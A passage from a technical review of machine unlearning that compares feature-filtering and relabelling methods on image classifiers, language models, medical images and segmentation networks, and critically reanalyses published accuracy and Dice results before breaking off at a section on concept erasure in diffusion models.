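Cheng and colleagues judged forgetting by accuracy and by a membership test, which classified 99% of the pictures to be forgotten as absent from the training data. They did not probe the hidden layers, so their network may still compute the features that identify aquarium fish.

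### Deleting the forget set's main directions

Other methods leave the network's weights unchanged and filter the features before they reach the classifier. Like the projection in POUR, they try to remove the forgotten part of $h(x)$ and let the rest through. *ESC* (Erasing Space Concept), by Lee, Park and colleagues, uses only the forget images and requires no training.

The method runs the forget images through the network once and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which their features are largest. It then discards the first few percent of these directions. The classifier receives $U_PU_P^{\top}h(x)$ instead of $h(x)$, where the columns of $U_P$ are the remaining directions.

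Lee and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could recover the forgotten classes from the filtered features. They removed one class from CIFAR-10, ten from CIFAR-100 and a tenth of the classes from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives probe accuracy on training images.

| Dataset | Forget: original | Forget: retrained | Forget: ESC | Retain: original | Retain: ESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 41.3% | 8.5% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
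| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 54.7% | 0.3% | 83.3% | 76.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.6% | 66.6% | 0.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The filtered features contain far less information about the forgotten classes than a retrained network's features would, which suits a method meant to delete knowledge outright. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, filtering barely reduced the probe's accuracy on the retained classes. On CIFAR-100, that accuracy fell by nearly 7 points, so some of the deleted directions also carried information needed to recognize those classes. The Tiny ImageNet network was a transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection, which may have helped it separate the classes.

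A second version, ESC-T, deletes individual entries of the direction matrix instead of whole directions. It trains a mask on the forget images until the network mislabels them, then rounds every value in the mask to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-100, this brought accuracy on the retained classes back to 80.5%, but it also raised the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes to 8.6%.

Such a filter removes more from a retained image the closer its features are to what is deleted. If the filter deletes one direction and the image's features have a cosine of $c$ with it, a share $1-c^2$ of their squared length survives. Lee and colleagues found cosines above 0.5 between the features of any two classes, and at 0.5 the share is 75%. At 0.95 it is only about 10%. The loss is harmless if the deleted part adds equally to the score of every retained label. But if the forget set is Persian cats labelled "cat",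 the largest direction of their features probably includes what distinguishes cats from dogs, and deleting it would remove the same information from images of tabbies.

The filter did almost nothing when the forget set was random. Lee and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, but the filtered network still labelled 100% of them correctly, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network. ESC still had the smallest average gap from retraining of all the methods they tested, because the average also includes retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership test. A method that barely changes the network does well on retain and test accuracy.

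### Learning which directions to keep

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, first asked whether retraining itself separates the data to be forgotten from the data to be retained. They computed the top few principal components of the retained features, which are the directions along which those features vary most, and used them as the columns of a matrix $U$. They then subtracted the mean from each image's features to get $z$, and measured how poorly these directions alone reproduce it by computing the error $\|UU^{\top}z-z\|$.

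In a network trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the errors for forget and retain images were very similar. In a network retrained without one class, the retained directions described the forgotten class much less well than the retained classes. When the forget set was a random sample from all classes, however, the two sets of errors largely overlapped even after retraining. The retrained network had not trained on that sample either, so leaving images out of training is not enough to make their errors differ clearly from those of retained images.

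The class result seems to contradict Seo and colleagues, who found that retraining brings forgotten features closer to the retained directions. The difference could come from the two measures, since dimensional alignment keeps the mean of the features and divides by their overall size, while the reconstruction error does neither.

An owner normally has no retrained network, so the method, called LOFT, has to create the separation in the original network's features. Let $p_f$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the forget set's and the retain set's variation that lie within the directions $U$. LOFT chooses $U$ to minimise

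$$J=p_f^2+(1-p_r)^2,$$

and the classifier then receives $UU^{\top}h(x)$. The calculation needs only the two covariance matrices, which summarise how the features vary together, so LOFT reads the images once.

Suppose a network has two independent features. The first holds 80% of the retain set's variation and 10% of the forget set's, and the second holds the rest of both. Keeping only the first gives $J=0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$, while keeping both gives $J=1$. So LOFT would drop the second feature, and the retained images would lose a fifth of their variation.

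A random forget set has no such feature to drop. If both sets vary in the same way, then $p_f=p_r=p$ for every choice of $U$, and $J=p^2+(1-p)^2$ is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, so strictly minimizing the objective would discard half the variation of every image. In practice, Fang and colleagues fix the number of directions beforehand, and a small random sample always differs a little from the rest by chance. The method can use those differences, but they are not features that the network uses only for the forget images.

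The experiments match this analysis. Fang and colleagues first used LOFT to remove four of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet from a Swin-T transformer. Accuracy on the forgotten training images fell to 1.5%, and test accuracy on the other classes was 74.3%, compared with 75.4% after retraining. LOFT's optimisation took a quarter of a second. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained images came even closer to the retrained network but took 218 seconds.

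The next experiment removed 1,000 random images out of 100,000. LOFT matched the retrained network exactly on a membership test, but it still labelled 83% of the forget images correctly, compared with 76% after retraining. Test accuracy fell from 74.6% to 68.1%. Accuracy on the retained training images fell by 7 points, so the network came to mislabel about 6,900 of them, along with about 170 forget images.

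Removing a whole class also sometimes reduced accuracy on the retained data. When Fang and colleagues used LOFT to remove one class from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, accuracy on retained training images stayed within 0.3 points of retraining. On retained test images, accuracy was 69.4%, 6 points below retraining and the lowest of the six methods they compared. The chosen directions evidently suited the training images better than new ones.

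Because the original weights do not change, damage does not build up over several requests. After four successive class removals from Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the remaining test images was 72.5%, compared with 73.4% for random relabelling with retained images and 10% without them. However, anyone who has the whole model can remove the projection and recover the original network. Fang and colleagues suggest merging the projection into the classifier before release, but the hidden layers would still compute everything they did before, as they do after ESC, and an attacker could train a new classifier on them. Even one-point contraction leaves information about the forgotten data in the earlier layers.

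### Disturbing only what the forgotten concept uses

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, try to change the network's weights without harming features that the forgotten class shares with other classes. In their example, forgetting dinosaurs should affect only the features that dinosaurs do not share with wolves.

One method uses a separate model that handles both images and text to judge whether sample images of one class show another, and treats the model's confidence as the similarity between the classes. It combines these similarities with the network's own predictions to rank possible new labels for each image to be forgotten. It then picks a label about 30% of the way down the ranking, because a closer label might leave the network's representation of the image unchanged and a more distant one might distort the network.

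Next, the method keeps the network's weights fixed and creates two image-sized noise patterns. The positive pattern makes the network more likely to predict the new label, and the negative one makes it less likely to predict the old label. The method adds a mixture of 70% positive and 30% negative noise to each forget image, then trains the network on these images with their new labels and on 10,000 retained images.

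When the data to be forgotten is a whole class, these methods come close to retraining but do little better than simpler methods. In a test of removing the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes was 75.8% with MeGU, 75.9% with Selective Synaptic Dampening and 76.2% after retraining. Accuracy on the rocket class was zero in all three cases.

The subclass tests are more relevant to the question of shared features. Wang and colleagues used MeGU to remove rockets from a transformer that had learned the 20 broad labels. Average retain accuracy was 2.5 points higher than with UNSIR and 3.7 points higher than with Amnesiac. But the adjacent data, the other vehicles under the same label, make up only four of the 99 retained subclasses. Even if the network had mislabelled every image in those four, the average would have dropped by only about 4 points.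 These averages therefore can't show whether MeGU preserved the shared features, and Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for the other vehicles.

MeGU made a ResNet-18 forget too much when the data to be forgotten were 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The unlearned network labelled 86% of those images correctly, compared with 94% for the retrained network. A membership attack scored 34% on the unlearned network and 74% on the retrained one. Wang and colleagues count the lower score as better security, but it is an error if the goal is to match retraining.

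### Language models under low and high overlap

RMU, the method that pushes a language model's hidden features for hazardous text towards random directions, treats every feature alike. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, push hardest on the features most active on the forget texts. If $v_f$ and $v_r$ are a feature's average activations on forget and retained texts, its importance is

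$$I=\log\Big(1+\frac{v_f}{v_r+\epsilon}\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method, SRMU, divides all the importances by the largest one. It then gives each feature a random sign and trains one layer of the model so that forget texts produce activations proportional to importance times sign. A second term holds the activations for retained texts in place.

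The selection is gradual. A feature with activations of 4 on forget texts and 1 on retained texts has an importance of $\log 5\approx1.61$. A shared feature with an activation of 2 on both has an importance of $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the first feature's importance is the largest, the shared feature still has a target 43% as large as the first feature's.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They took the retain texts from Wikipedia for low overlap with the forget texts, and from the same field as the forget texts for high overlap. In the high-overlap condition, the forget and retain texts shared 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of pairs of neighbouring words in biology, and 27.5% and 12.3% in cybersecurity.

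The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions and on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Adaptive RMU adjusts the strength of RMU's push based on the size of the activations.

| Overlap | Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Low | RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
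| Low | Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Low | SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| High | RMU | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| High | Adaptive RMU | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| High | SRMU | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

At low overlap, all three methods brought performance on hazardous knowledge close to guessing, and SRMU was only slightly better than RMU. At high overlap, all three removed less of that knowledge and damaged general ability more. SRMU had a clear advantage in biology, where it left about a third of the model's margin over guessing, compared with about 60% for the other two. In cybersecurity, where the texts share more words, it left 61%, and its lead over Adaptive RMU was only 0.6 points.

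The comparison between low and high overlap does not isolate the effect of shared features, because the two sets of texts also protected different knowledge. Training with the Wikipedia texts directly protected the general knowledge that MMLU tests. Training with the specialist texts protected harmless biology or cybersecurity instead, so some loss on MMLU is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues did not separately test this adjacent knowledge, so SRMU may have forgotten more hazardous biology by also forgetting more harmless biology.

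### Which gains survive close neighbours

A fair test needs retained data similar to the forget set. Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, build such a set from the retained images whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the forget images. Their method chooses which weights to change based on how much each weight matters to both sets, whereas earlier methods considered only the forget set. It reduced the damage to performance on the similar images in all eleven settings they tried, but every setting used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10.

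The two-stage method has the strongest evidence, because Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy on adjacent data in five tasks and compared the method with several others. Its gains hold when the forgotten kind looks different from its neighbours, as aquarium fish do from sharks. They shrink when only age or glasses distinguish the two, and then they carry over poorly to new photographs. ESC and LOFT work well on whole classes, but on random samples one left the forget images correctly labelled and the other harmed performance on all the data. The averages for MeGU and the MMLU scores for SRMU don't show whether either method separates forgetting from retention.

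The methods that did best on close neighbours also used the most information about them. The two-stage method trains directly on the adjacent data, and selective gradient masking requires someone to label the data before the original training. A hospital whose old camera left a distinct colour cast could reasonably try the two-stage method if it kept photographs from the other cameras and tested the network on new photographs. None of these methods reliably separates forgetting from retention for fifty patients who withdrew consent.

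## Medical images and scans

Two patients' retinas look far more alike than an aquarium fish and a shark do. Both retinas have an optic disc with blood vessels branching from it, and disease may change only a few small areas. If shared features cause collateral damage, making a network forget some medical images should considerably worsen its performance on the rest.

Pretraining adds to the overlap. Hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train a network from random weights, so they usually start from one pretrained on a large image collection. Cheng and colleagues name correlated features from such pretraining as one reason unlearning harms related retained data. A retrained model normally starts from the same pretrained network, so it has these features too.

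The equipment also affects the whole image. A camera's lens, sensor and software alter colour, sharpness and noise, so covering one corner of a photograph doesn't remove their influence. Satellite sensors leave similar traces, but most of the evidence about unlearning in specialised images comes from medical images.

Overlap should be greatest in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, or every voxel (a small cube) in a 3D scan, for example as "vessel" or "background". A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, and a scan of 56 × 448 × 448 voxels has 11.2 million positions. To fail on one patient's scan, the network must mislabel many small patches that are nearly identical to patches from other patients.

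### Scanner and patient traces in the features

Researchers were already trying to remove scanner traces from features for other reasons. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, wanted to combine brain scans from several machines for tasks such as estimating a person's age. Their training repeats three steps. The network first learns the task. A second classifier then learns to name the scanner from the network's features. Finally, the network changes its features until that classifier spreads its probability evenly over the scanners. If the classifier gives $N$ scanners the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the last step minimises

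$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p_n,$$

which is smallest when every $p_n$ equals $1/N$. With two scanners, the loss is 1.20 when the classifier is 90% sure of one of them and 0.69 when it can only guess.

The method made the scanner much harder to identify while the network still performed its main task. But this is easier than deleting a scanner's data, because all the scans stay in the training set and the network doesn't have to fail on any of them.

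Removing information about the scanner is harder when the scanner is related to what the network predicts. If one machine scanned mostly older people, signs of age would also identify the machine, and removing everything that identifies the machine would remove information about age. For such data, Dinsdale and colleagues applied the removal step only to people in the age range that the scanners shared.

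Information about a patient's attributes can be just as widespread. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays. When comparing a patient from a given group with one from outside it, the networks scored the patient from the group higher 91 to 99% of the time. They still did well after the researchers removed fine or coarse detail from the images, so the signal was not confined to either kind.

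Part of that signal may come from the equipment. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings affected the networks' predictions of race. Removing traces of a machine from a network could therefore change how it treats particular groups of patients, and vice versa.

A network's features can contain an attribute that its diagnoses do not depend on. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) warn in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that training a new classifier to recover an attribute from the features cannot show that the network uses that attribute. If a linear probe could identify images from the old camera using the features of a hospital's network, the hospital would still have to test whether the camera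 affects the diagnoses.

### How relabelling removes a camera

Nahass and colleagues tested unlearning on exactly this kind of request. Their method searches for a slightly altered version of each forget image that the original network labels differently, then trains the network to give the unaltered image that new label. Let $\delta$ be the change to the pixels and $g$ the direction in which the loss for the true label rises fastest. At step $t$, the search updates

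$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\frac{c}{t}\,\operatorname{sign}(g-\lambda\delta+\gamma z),$$

where $z$ is random noise, $c$ sets the step size, $\lambda$ penalises large changes and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the noise. (The main text of the paper adds the $\lambda$ term, but the objective in its appendix requires subtracting it, since adding it would push the altered image further away.)

The noise is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at poor stopping points. If a pixel's gradient is as large as the noise scale and the penalty is off, a step still moves that pixel in the right direction 84% of the time. When $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, the method reduces to boundary unlearning. Yu and colleagues probed the hidden layers after boundary unlearning and found that it had left extra information there.

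Nahass and colleagues prove that the search converges, but their proof covers only the choice of new labels and does not limit how much predictions on retained images can worsen. In the default setting, the network trains only on relabelled forget images, so nothing in the training preserves its other predictions. An optional term adds the loss on retained images. On CIFAR-10, that term generally raised retain accuracy but made the network forget less.

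### The withdrawn camera

The retinal dataset contains 1,000 photographs, each from a different patient, with three labels: diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and other retinal disorders. The researchers set aside a fifth of the photographs for testing. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, then tried to remove the influence of one imaging device, the Cirrus 800 FA.

A second dataset contains cropped pictures of eyes from healthy people, patients with thyroid eye disease and patients with malformations of the face and skull. The forget set was the eyes with a wide lid opening, at least 12 mm from top to bottom according to the text but 11 mm according to some captions. The table gives accuracy on test images for both removals.

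| Method | Camera: retain | Camera: forget | Wide lids: retain | Wide lids: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 71% | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 81% | 88% | 63% |
| Gradient ascent | 64% | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| First layers frozen, rest fine-tuned | 70% | 79% | 92% | 88% |
| First layers frozen, rest retrained | 70% | 79% | 94% | 88% |
| SCRUB | 70% | 82% | 91% | 38% |
| Boundary unlearning | 49% | 9% | 91% | 50% |
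| Nahass and colleagues | 51% | 10% | 91% | 38% |

No method matched the retrained model on the camera. SCRUB and the methods with frozen layers kept accuracy on retained photographs at 70% but hardly forgot anything. The two boundary methods did forget, but their accuracy on retained photographs fell by about 20 points.

A forget accuracy of 10% is well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. To be wrong this often, the network must still compute something about the disease. Someone who knew that a photograph came from the old camera could discard the network's answer, pick one of the other two labels at random, and be right 45% of the time.

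The retrained model's accuracy was 55% on the old camera's photographs, 16 points lower than on the rest. The overlap between cameras was therefore large, but features learned from other cameras carried over only partly. Fine-tuning and the methods with frozen layers left accuracy on the old camera's photographs at around 80%, which suggests that the original network had learned something specific to them.

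The network's first layers seem to hold much of what it had learned from the old camera. In one method, the researchers froze these layers and retrained the rest using only the photographs to be kept. The resulting network labelled 79% of the old camera's photographs correctly, 24 percentage points more than a fully retrained network. The other layers were retrained without those photographs, so the frozen ones probably account for the difference. This agrees with the chest X-ray probes by Yu and colleagues, who found leftover information at every depth they tested.

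The test set is small, but a difference of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the reported forget accuracies differ by only one percentage point, so if each comes from a single run, the test included more than 50 photographs from the old camera.

### Camera or disease

Another possible explanation for the camera results is that the relabelling taught the network to avoid the label "glaucoma" in general. This would have happened if most of the old camera's photographs showed glaucoma. Nahass and colleagues state that the forget images were spread across several classes, but their limitations discussion gives the example of glaucoma cases tied to a withdrawn scanner.

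Suppose that 90% of the old camera's photographs and a third of the others show glaucoma, and that the unlearned network never outputs that label. Its forget accuracy can be at most 10%. If it otherwise performs as well as the retrained model, it labels about 47% of the retained photographs correctly. Both figures are close to the measured ones, even though this hypothetical network cannot distinguish between the cameras.

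In one pair of photographs of the same disease, the network got the old camera's picture wrong and the other one right. A single pair cannot rule out the alternative. Measuring accuracy separately for each disease and camera would be a much better test, and a hospital should do this before and after any such removal.

### Poor features or shared ones

Nahass and colleagues also plotted the photographs' features in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours close. Points with different labels were mixed together for the original, retrained and unlearned networks. The researchers attribute this to the original network's poor features rather than to a failure of unlearning.

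They are probably right about the map, because the mixing was there before unlearning and even the retrained model labelled only 71% of the retained photographs correctly. The original network had learned a difficult task from about 800 photographs. When predictions are this uncertain, a small change to the weights can change the predicted labels of many images, so poor features may also have made the damage worse.

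But they cannot explain the whole loss of retain accuracy, because SCRUB and the methods with frozen layers started from the same original network and kept 70%. The loss appeared only in the methods that made the network fail on the old camera. The researchers give a second explanation in their limitations section, which is that the forget and retain data are entangled.

Better features might even increase the overlap between cameras. An ideal network for diagnosis would give two photographs of the same disease similar features whichever camera took them, so each disease would form a clear cluster with both cameras mixed inside it. Tang and colleagues expect such mixing after retraining. It is an obstacle only if the owner wants the network to fail on one camera, because an unlearning method would need a difference between the cameras to do that.

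A t-SNE map is not enough to determine how much the features of photographs from different cameras overlap, because it distorts distances and its clusters depend on the settings. The hospital could train a linear probe to identify the camera and test it on new photographs. Testing on the same photographs would be useless, since a plane can divide 1,000 images with 2,048 features in almost any way. The hospital could also train the original network on more data. Nahass and colleagues drew their 1,000 photographs from a collection of over 3 million images, so a larger version of the experiment may be possible.

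### Eight wide eyes

The results for wide lid openings look better. Retain accuracy stayed at 91%, compared with 97% after retraining, while forget accuracy fell to 38%. However, every forget accuracy in this experiment is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding, so the test set probably contained only eight forget images. The paper does not give the number.

The membership test results also suggest a very small sample, because their averages and standard deviations match what five rounds with two test images each would produce.

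If there were eight images, the retrained model labelled all eight correctly, boundary unlearning four, and Nahass and colleagues' method three. The 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's accuracy starts at 63%, which supports the claim that a retrained model still recognises these eyes. But the experiment is too small to rank the two unlearning methods, because their results differ by one image and the interval for three correct out of eight runs from about 9% to 76%.

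The overlap is partly medical, because a wide lid opening is a common feature of thyroid eye disease. The property that defines the forget set is therefore also evidence for one of the diagnoses. Lid opening is also a continuous measurement. An eye that opens 11.9 mm is in the retain set and one that opens 12.0 mm is in the forget set, but no network could be expected to have separate features for the two.

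The sources of the pictures make retain accuracy harder to interpret. All the healthy eyes came from a public database of faces, and the others came from patients. A network could recognise many healthy eyes by their lighting or background, and it would keep that ability even if unlearning damaged the features it uses to detect disease.

The researchers warn that a network deliberately made to fail on deleted data could misdiagnose a patient who had asked for deletion and later returned to the hospital. It could also perform worse for a whole subgroup. They recommend a register of the patients and groups whose data a hospital has unlearned, and rules that keep the network from diagnosing them.

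### Removing part of a diagnosis

Nahass and colleagues ran larger tests on two public datasets, one of brain MRI slices and one of retinal photographs. They removed between 1% and 100% of the examples of one diagnosis. The table compares retain accuracy after retraining and after their method.

| Share of the diagnosis removed | Brain: retrained | Brain: unlearned | Retina: retrained | Retina: unlearned |
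|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 64% | 91% | 78% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% | 92% | 84% |
| 75% | 95% | 65% | 94% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 94% | 99% |

In the brain scans, the damage spread well beyond the adjacent retain set. When a quarter of the scans with one diagnosis were removed, the remaining three quarters made up 20 to 27% of the retained scans, assuming the classes were equally large. (I give a range because the paper reports three classes in one place and four in another.) Mislabelling all of these scans would have lowered retain accuracy by at most 27 points, but it fell by 31. When all the scans with that diagnosis were in the forget set, accuracy on the other diagnoses was still 20 points below the retrained model's.

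The retinal results are consistent with damage to the adjacent set alone. Retain accuracy was lowest when most of the affected diagnosis remained in the retain set, and it recovered as that share shrank. The method also forgot less in these cases. When a quarter of the diagnosis was removed, forget accuracy was 42% for the retina and 3% for the brain, so the damage in the two datasets does not reflect equal amounts of forgetting.

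The retinal photographs may also have been unusually easy to separate. According to the paper's list of sources, every glaucoma photograph came from two public collections, and every photograph labelled "other" came from a third. A network could partly identify the disease from the look of the collection, including traces left by the equipment. In a real hospital, each camera is used for patients with several diseases, so those traces would be less helpful in telling the labels apart.

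Less aggressive methods did better on the brain scans. When used to remove three quarters of the scans with one diagnosis, gradient ascent kept retain accuracy at 95% and lowered forget accuracy to 36%, below the retrained model's 54%. So the losses in the table depend on the method as well as the images. Lowering forget accuracy to near zero would still have caused more damage.

Nahass and colleagues suggest joining the hidden layers of one unlearned network to the classifier of another, then briefly training the result on retained data. They tested this by removing a whole class of CIFAR-10. After one pass through the retained data, forget accuracy was zero and retain accuracy was 90.7%. They write that this surpassed retraining, but in their own table the retrained model also has zero forget accuracy, and its retain accuracy is higher, at 97.5%. Because they tried the method only on CIFAR-10,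 their results are not evidence that the two goals can be separated for a camera.

There is a similar disagreement over *Forget-MI* (Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues, 2025), which removes patients' data from a model that combines medical images with written notes. The paper reports test performance equal to that of the retrained model, but a reviewer for the conference that published it judged that performance degraded significantly.

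### Forgetting lesions and vessels pixel by pixel

Segmentation studies measure the overlap between the area that a network marks and the area that an expert marked. If $A$ and $B$ are these two areas, the Dice score is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The Dice score is 1 when two areas match perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap. If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8. The score measures overlap between outlined areas in an image, not between features in a network.

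In *Erase to Retain*, Datta and Alam (2025) try to make a network forget skin lesions or retinal vessels in particular images. They freeze the original network and add small parts called low-rank adapters to its later layers. An adapter changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W+BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. They train only $A$ and $B$, which leaves 0.74 million adjustable numbers out of 25.17 million.

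On retained images, the adapted network learns from the correct outlines and the original network's outputs. On forget images, it learns to label every pixel as background. Datta and Alam give the forget images three times their normal weight in training.

Other parts of the paper describe different procedures. The abstract describes a forgetting phase followed by a repair phase that trains only the final layer. A theoretical section describes training that pushes predictions towards the opposite of the correct outline and also rewards uncertainty. An all-background prediction, a reversed outline and an uncertain prediction are different targets, so it is unclear which procedure produced the results.

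The forget set was a random tenth of each dataset's training images. For skin lesions, that is about 259 of 2,594 photographs. The retinal dataset has only 28 images in total, so its forget set has at most about three. Two experts outlined the retinal vessels separately. The table gives Dice scores before and after unlearning.

| Task | Retain | Forget | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.93 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.78 |
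| Vessels, first expert | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Vessels, second expert | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

In the skin-lesion experiment, the Dice score fell by 0.30 on the forget images, 0.16 on retained images and 0.12 on new ones. These figures contradict Datta and Alam's description of the result as targeted forgetting without collateral damage. By their own criterion, the drop on the forget set should be much larger than the other two, but it was less than twice the drop on retained images.

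The vessel results come closer to the claim, since scores on retained and new images hardly changed. Datta and Alam suggest that forgetting is more precise for vessels because their spatial pattern is consistent. The size of the forget set could also explain the difference. A network can learn to recognise two or three photographs and give a wrong answer only for those, while 259 varied lesions are harder to single out. Removing three lesion photographs, or many more vessel photographs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

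The paper doesn't compare any of these results with a retrained model. Because the forget set is a random sample, the original network's score on new images gives a rough estimate of how a retrained model would score on it. For skin lesions, the estimate is about 0.90, slightly below the original 0.93. Unlearning lowered the forget score to 0.63 and also lowered the scores on all the other images. For vessels, the estimate is about 0.70, so the scores of 0.64 and 0.62 after unlearning are too low by a smaller margin.

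Datta and Alam also used the method on a network that sorts skin lesions into nine types. Accuracy fell from 87% to 64% on the forget images and rose from 84% to 91% on the retained ones. Accuracy on test images fell from 62% to 56%. A forget accuracy of 64% may be close to what retraining would have produced, since the original network labelled only 62% of images it had not seen correctly. The rise on retained images probably reflects extra training on them, because accuracy on test images fell.

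The adapters are meant to keep the forgetting local, and they do limit the kinds of change that training can make, but each adapter acts on every pixel of every image that passes through its layer. The paper's bound on the change in the weights grows with the size of $A$ and $B$, so it guarantees little unless those stay small. It also doesn't limit the loss for retained patients.

Anyone who has the adapters as separate parts can remove them and restore the original network. Datta and Alam list this as an advantage because a hospital could reverse a mistake. But if a patient asked for deletion, the hospital still has everything the original network learned from that patient's image.

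### Forgetting two brains out of ten

In *To forget is to preserve*, Singh, Singh and Arora (2026) used whole 3D brain MRI scans of ten elderly people. They started from a 3D ResNet-50 pretrained on other medical scans, trained it on all ten people to separate the brain from everything else, and then tried to make it forget two of them.

They compared six strategies:

- Gradient ascent lowers the loss on the eight retained scans and raises it on the other two, with half the weight.
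- Random labels gives each voxel of the forgotten scans a new random label on every pass, while the retained scans keep their true labels.
- Random encoder replaces the hidden features of forgotten scans with noise of the same mean and spread, then trains the network to produce the correct outline from that noise.
- Learn others trains the hidden layers to give forgotten scans the average features of retained scans.
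- Learn noise does the same with random features as the target.
- Fixed decoder freezes the final layers and pushes the outputs for forgotten scans away from the original ones.

The table gives Dice scores after 20 and 50 passes through the data.

| Strategy | Retain, 20 passes | Forget, 20 passes | Retain, 50 passes | Forget, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
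| Gradient ascent | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Random labels | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Random encoder | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Learn others | 0.13 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Learn noise | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Singh and colleagues recommend the random-label strategy, which gave the largest gap between retained and forgotten scans. It still lowered the retain score by 0.15, even though the network kept training on the eight retained scans with correct labels. No strategy brought the forget score near zero without lowering the retain score by at least that much. With the fixed decoder, longer training made the network perform better on the two forgotten people than on the other eight, the opposite of the intended result.

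The two strategies that moved hidden features towards an average or towards noise also ruined the network's performance on the retained scans. This could mean that the features were strongly shared, since the same process also trained the network to preserve the features of retained scans, but Singh and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high. The description of "learn others" also has a problem. The strategy averages over the retained scans in the current batch, but each batch contained only one scan, so a forgotten scan had no retained scans to average.

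The random encoder barely forgot anything, perhaps because of its design. It trains the network to draw the correct outline from noise, but never to draw a wrong one from the features of the real scan. Its high forget score is therefore weak evidence about shared features.

With random labels, the recommended network probably labelled nearly everything in the two forgotten scans as background instead of becoming uncertain. When two labels are equally likely, the best response is a probability of 50% at every voxel, which would make the average error 0.5. The measured error on the forgotten scans was 0.18, close to the 0.19 of the "learn others" network, which found none of the brain in those scans. A blank result for two particular scans would make them easy to identify as the forgotten ones.

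Singh and colleagues say unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the deleted people's scans, but they measure success by how close the forget score comes to zero. A model trained only on the other eight brains would presumably still find most of the brain in a scan it had never seen, because the boundary between brain and skull looks similar in everyone. They don't report results for a retrained model or for any scan outside the original ten. Training the original network took 400 seconds, so retraining on eight scans would probably have taken five to six minutes.

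## Removing concepts from image generators

The owner of an image generator usually wants to remove a whole concept, such as horses, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. Retraining a large generator is prohibitively expensive, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) points out, so researchers have no retrained model to imitate. They want the generator to stop drawing the concept and draw everything else as before.

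### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to compressed versions of pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version and a caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) describes how the prompt enters an image generator through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and each layer computes keys $k$ and values $v$ from them. Each region of the picture has a query $q$ and receives $\operatorname{softmax}(qk^{\top})v$, a mixture of the values weighted by how well the query matches each key. A region that is turning into a mane would therefore give a large weight to the value for "horse".

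At each step, the model predicts the noise both with the prompt $p$ and with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon(\varnothing)+\omega\,[\epsilon(p)-\epsilon(\varnothing)],$$

where $\omega$ is often 7.5. Some erasure methods also subtract a term that points towards the unwanted concept. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a weak push leaves the concept in place, while a strong one also suppresses harmless features.

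Other methods change the weights. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the common form of the training objective:

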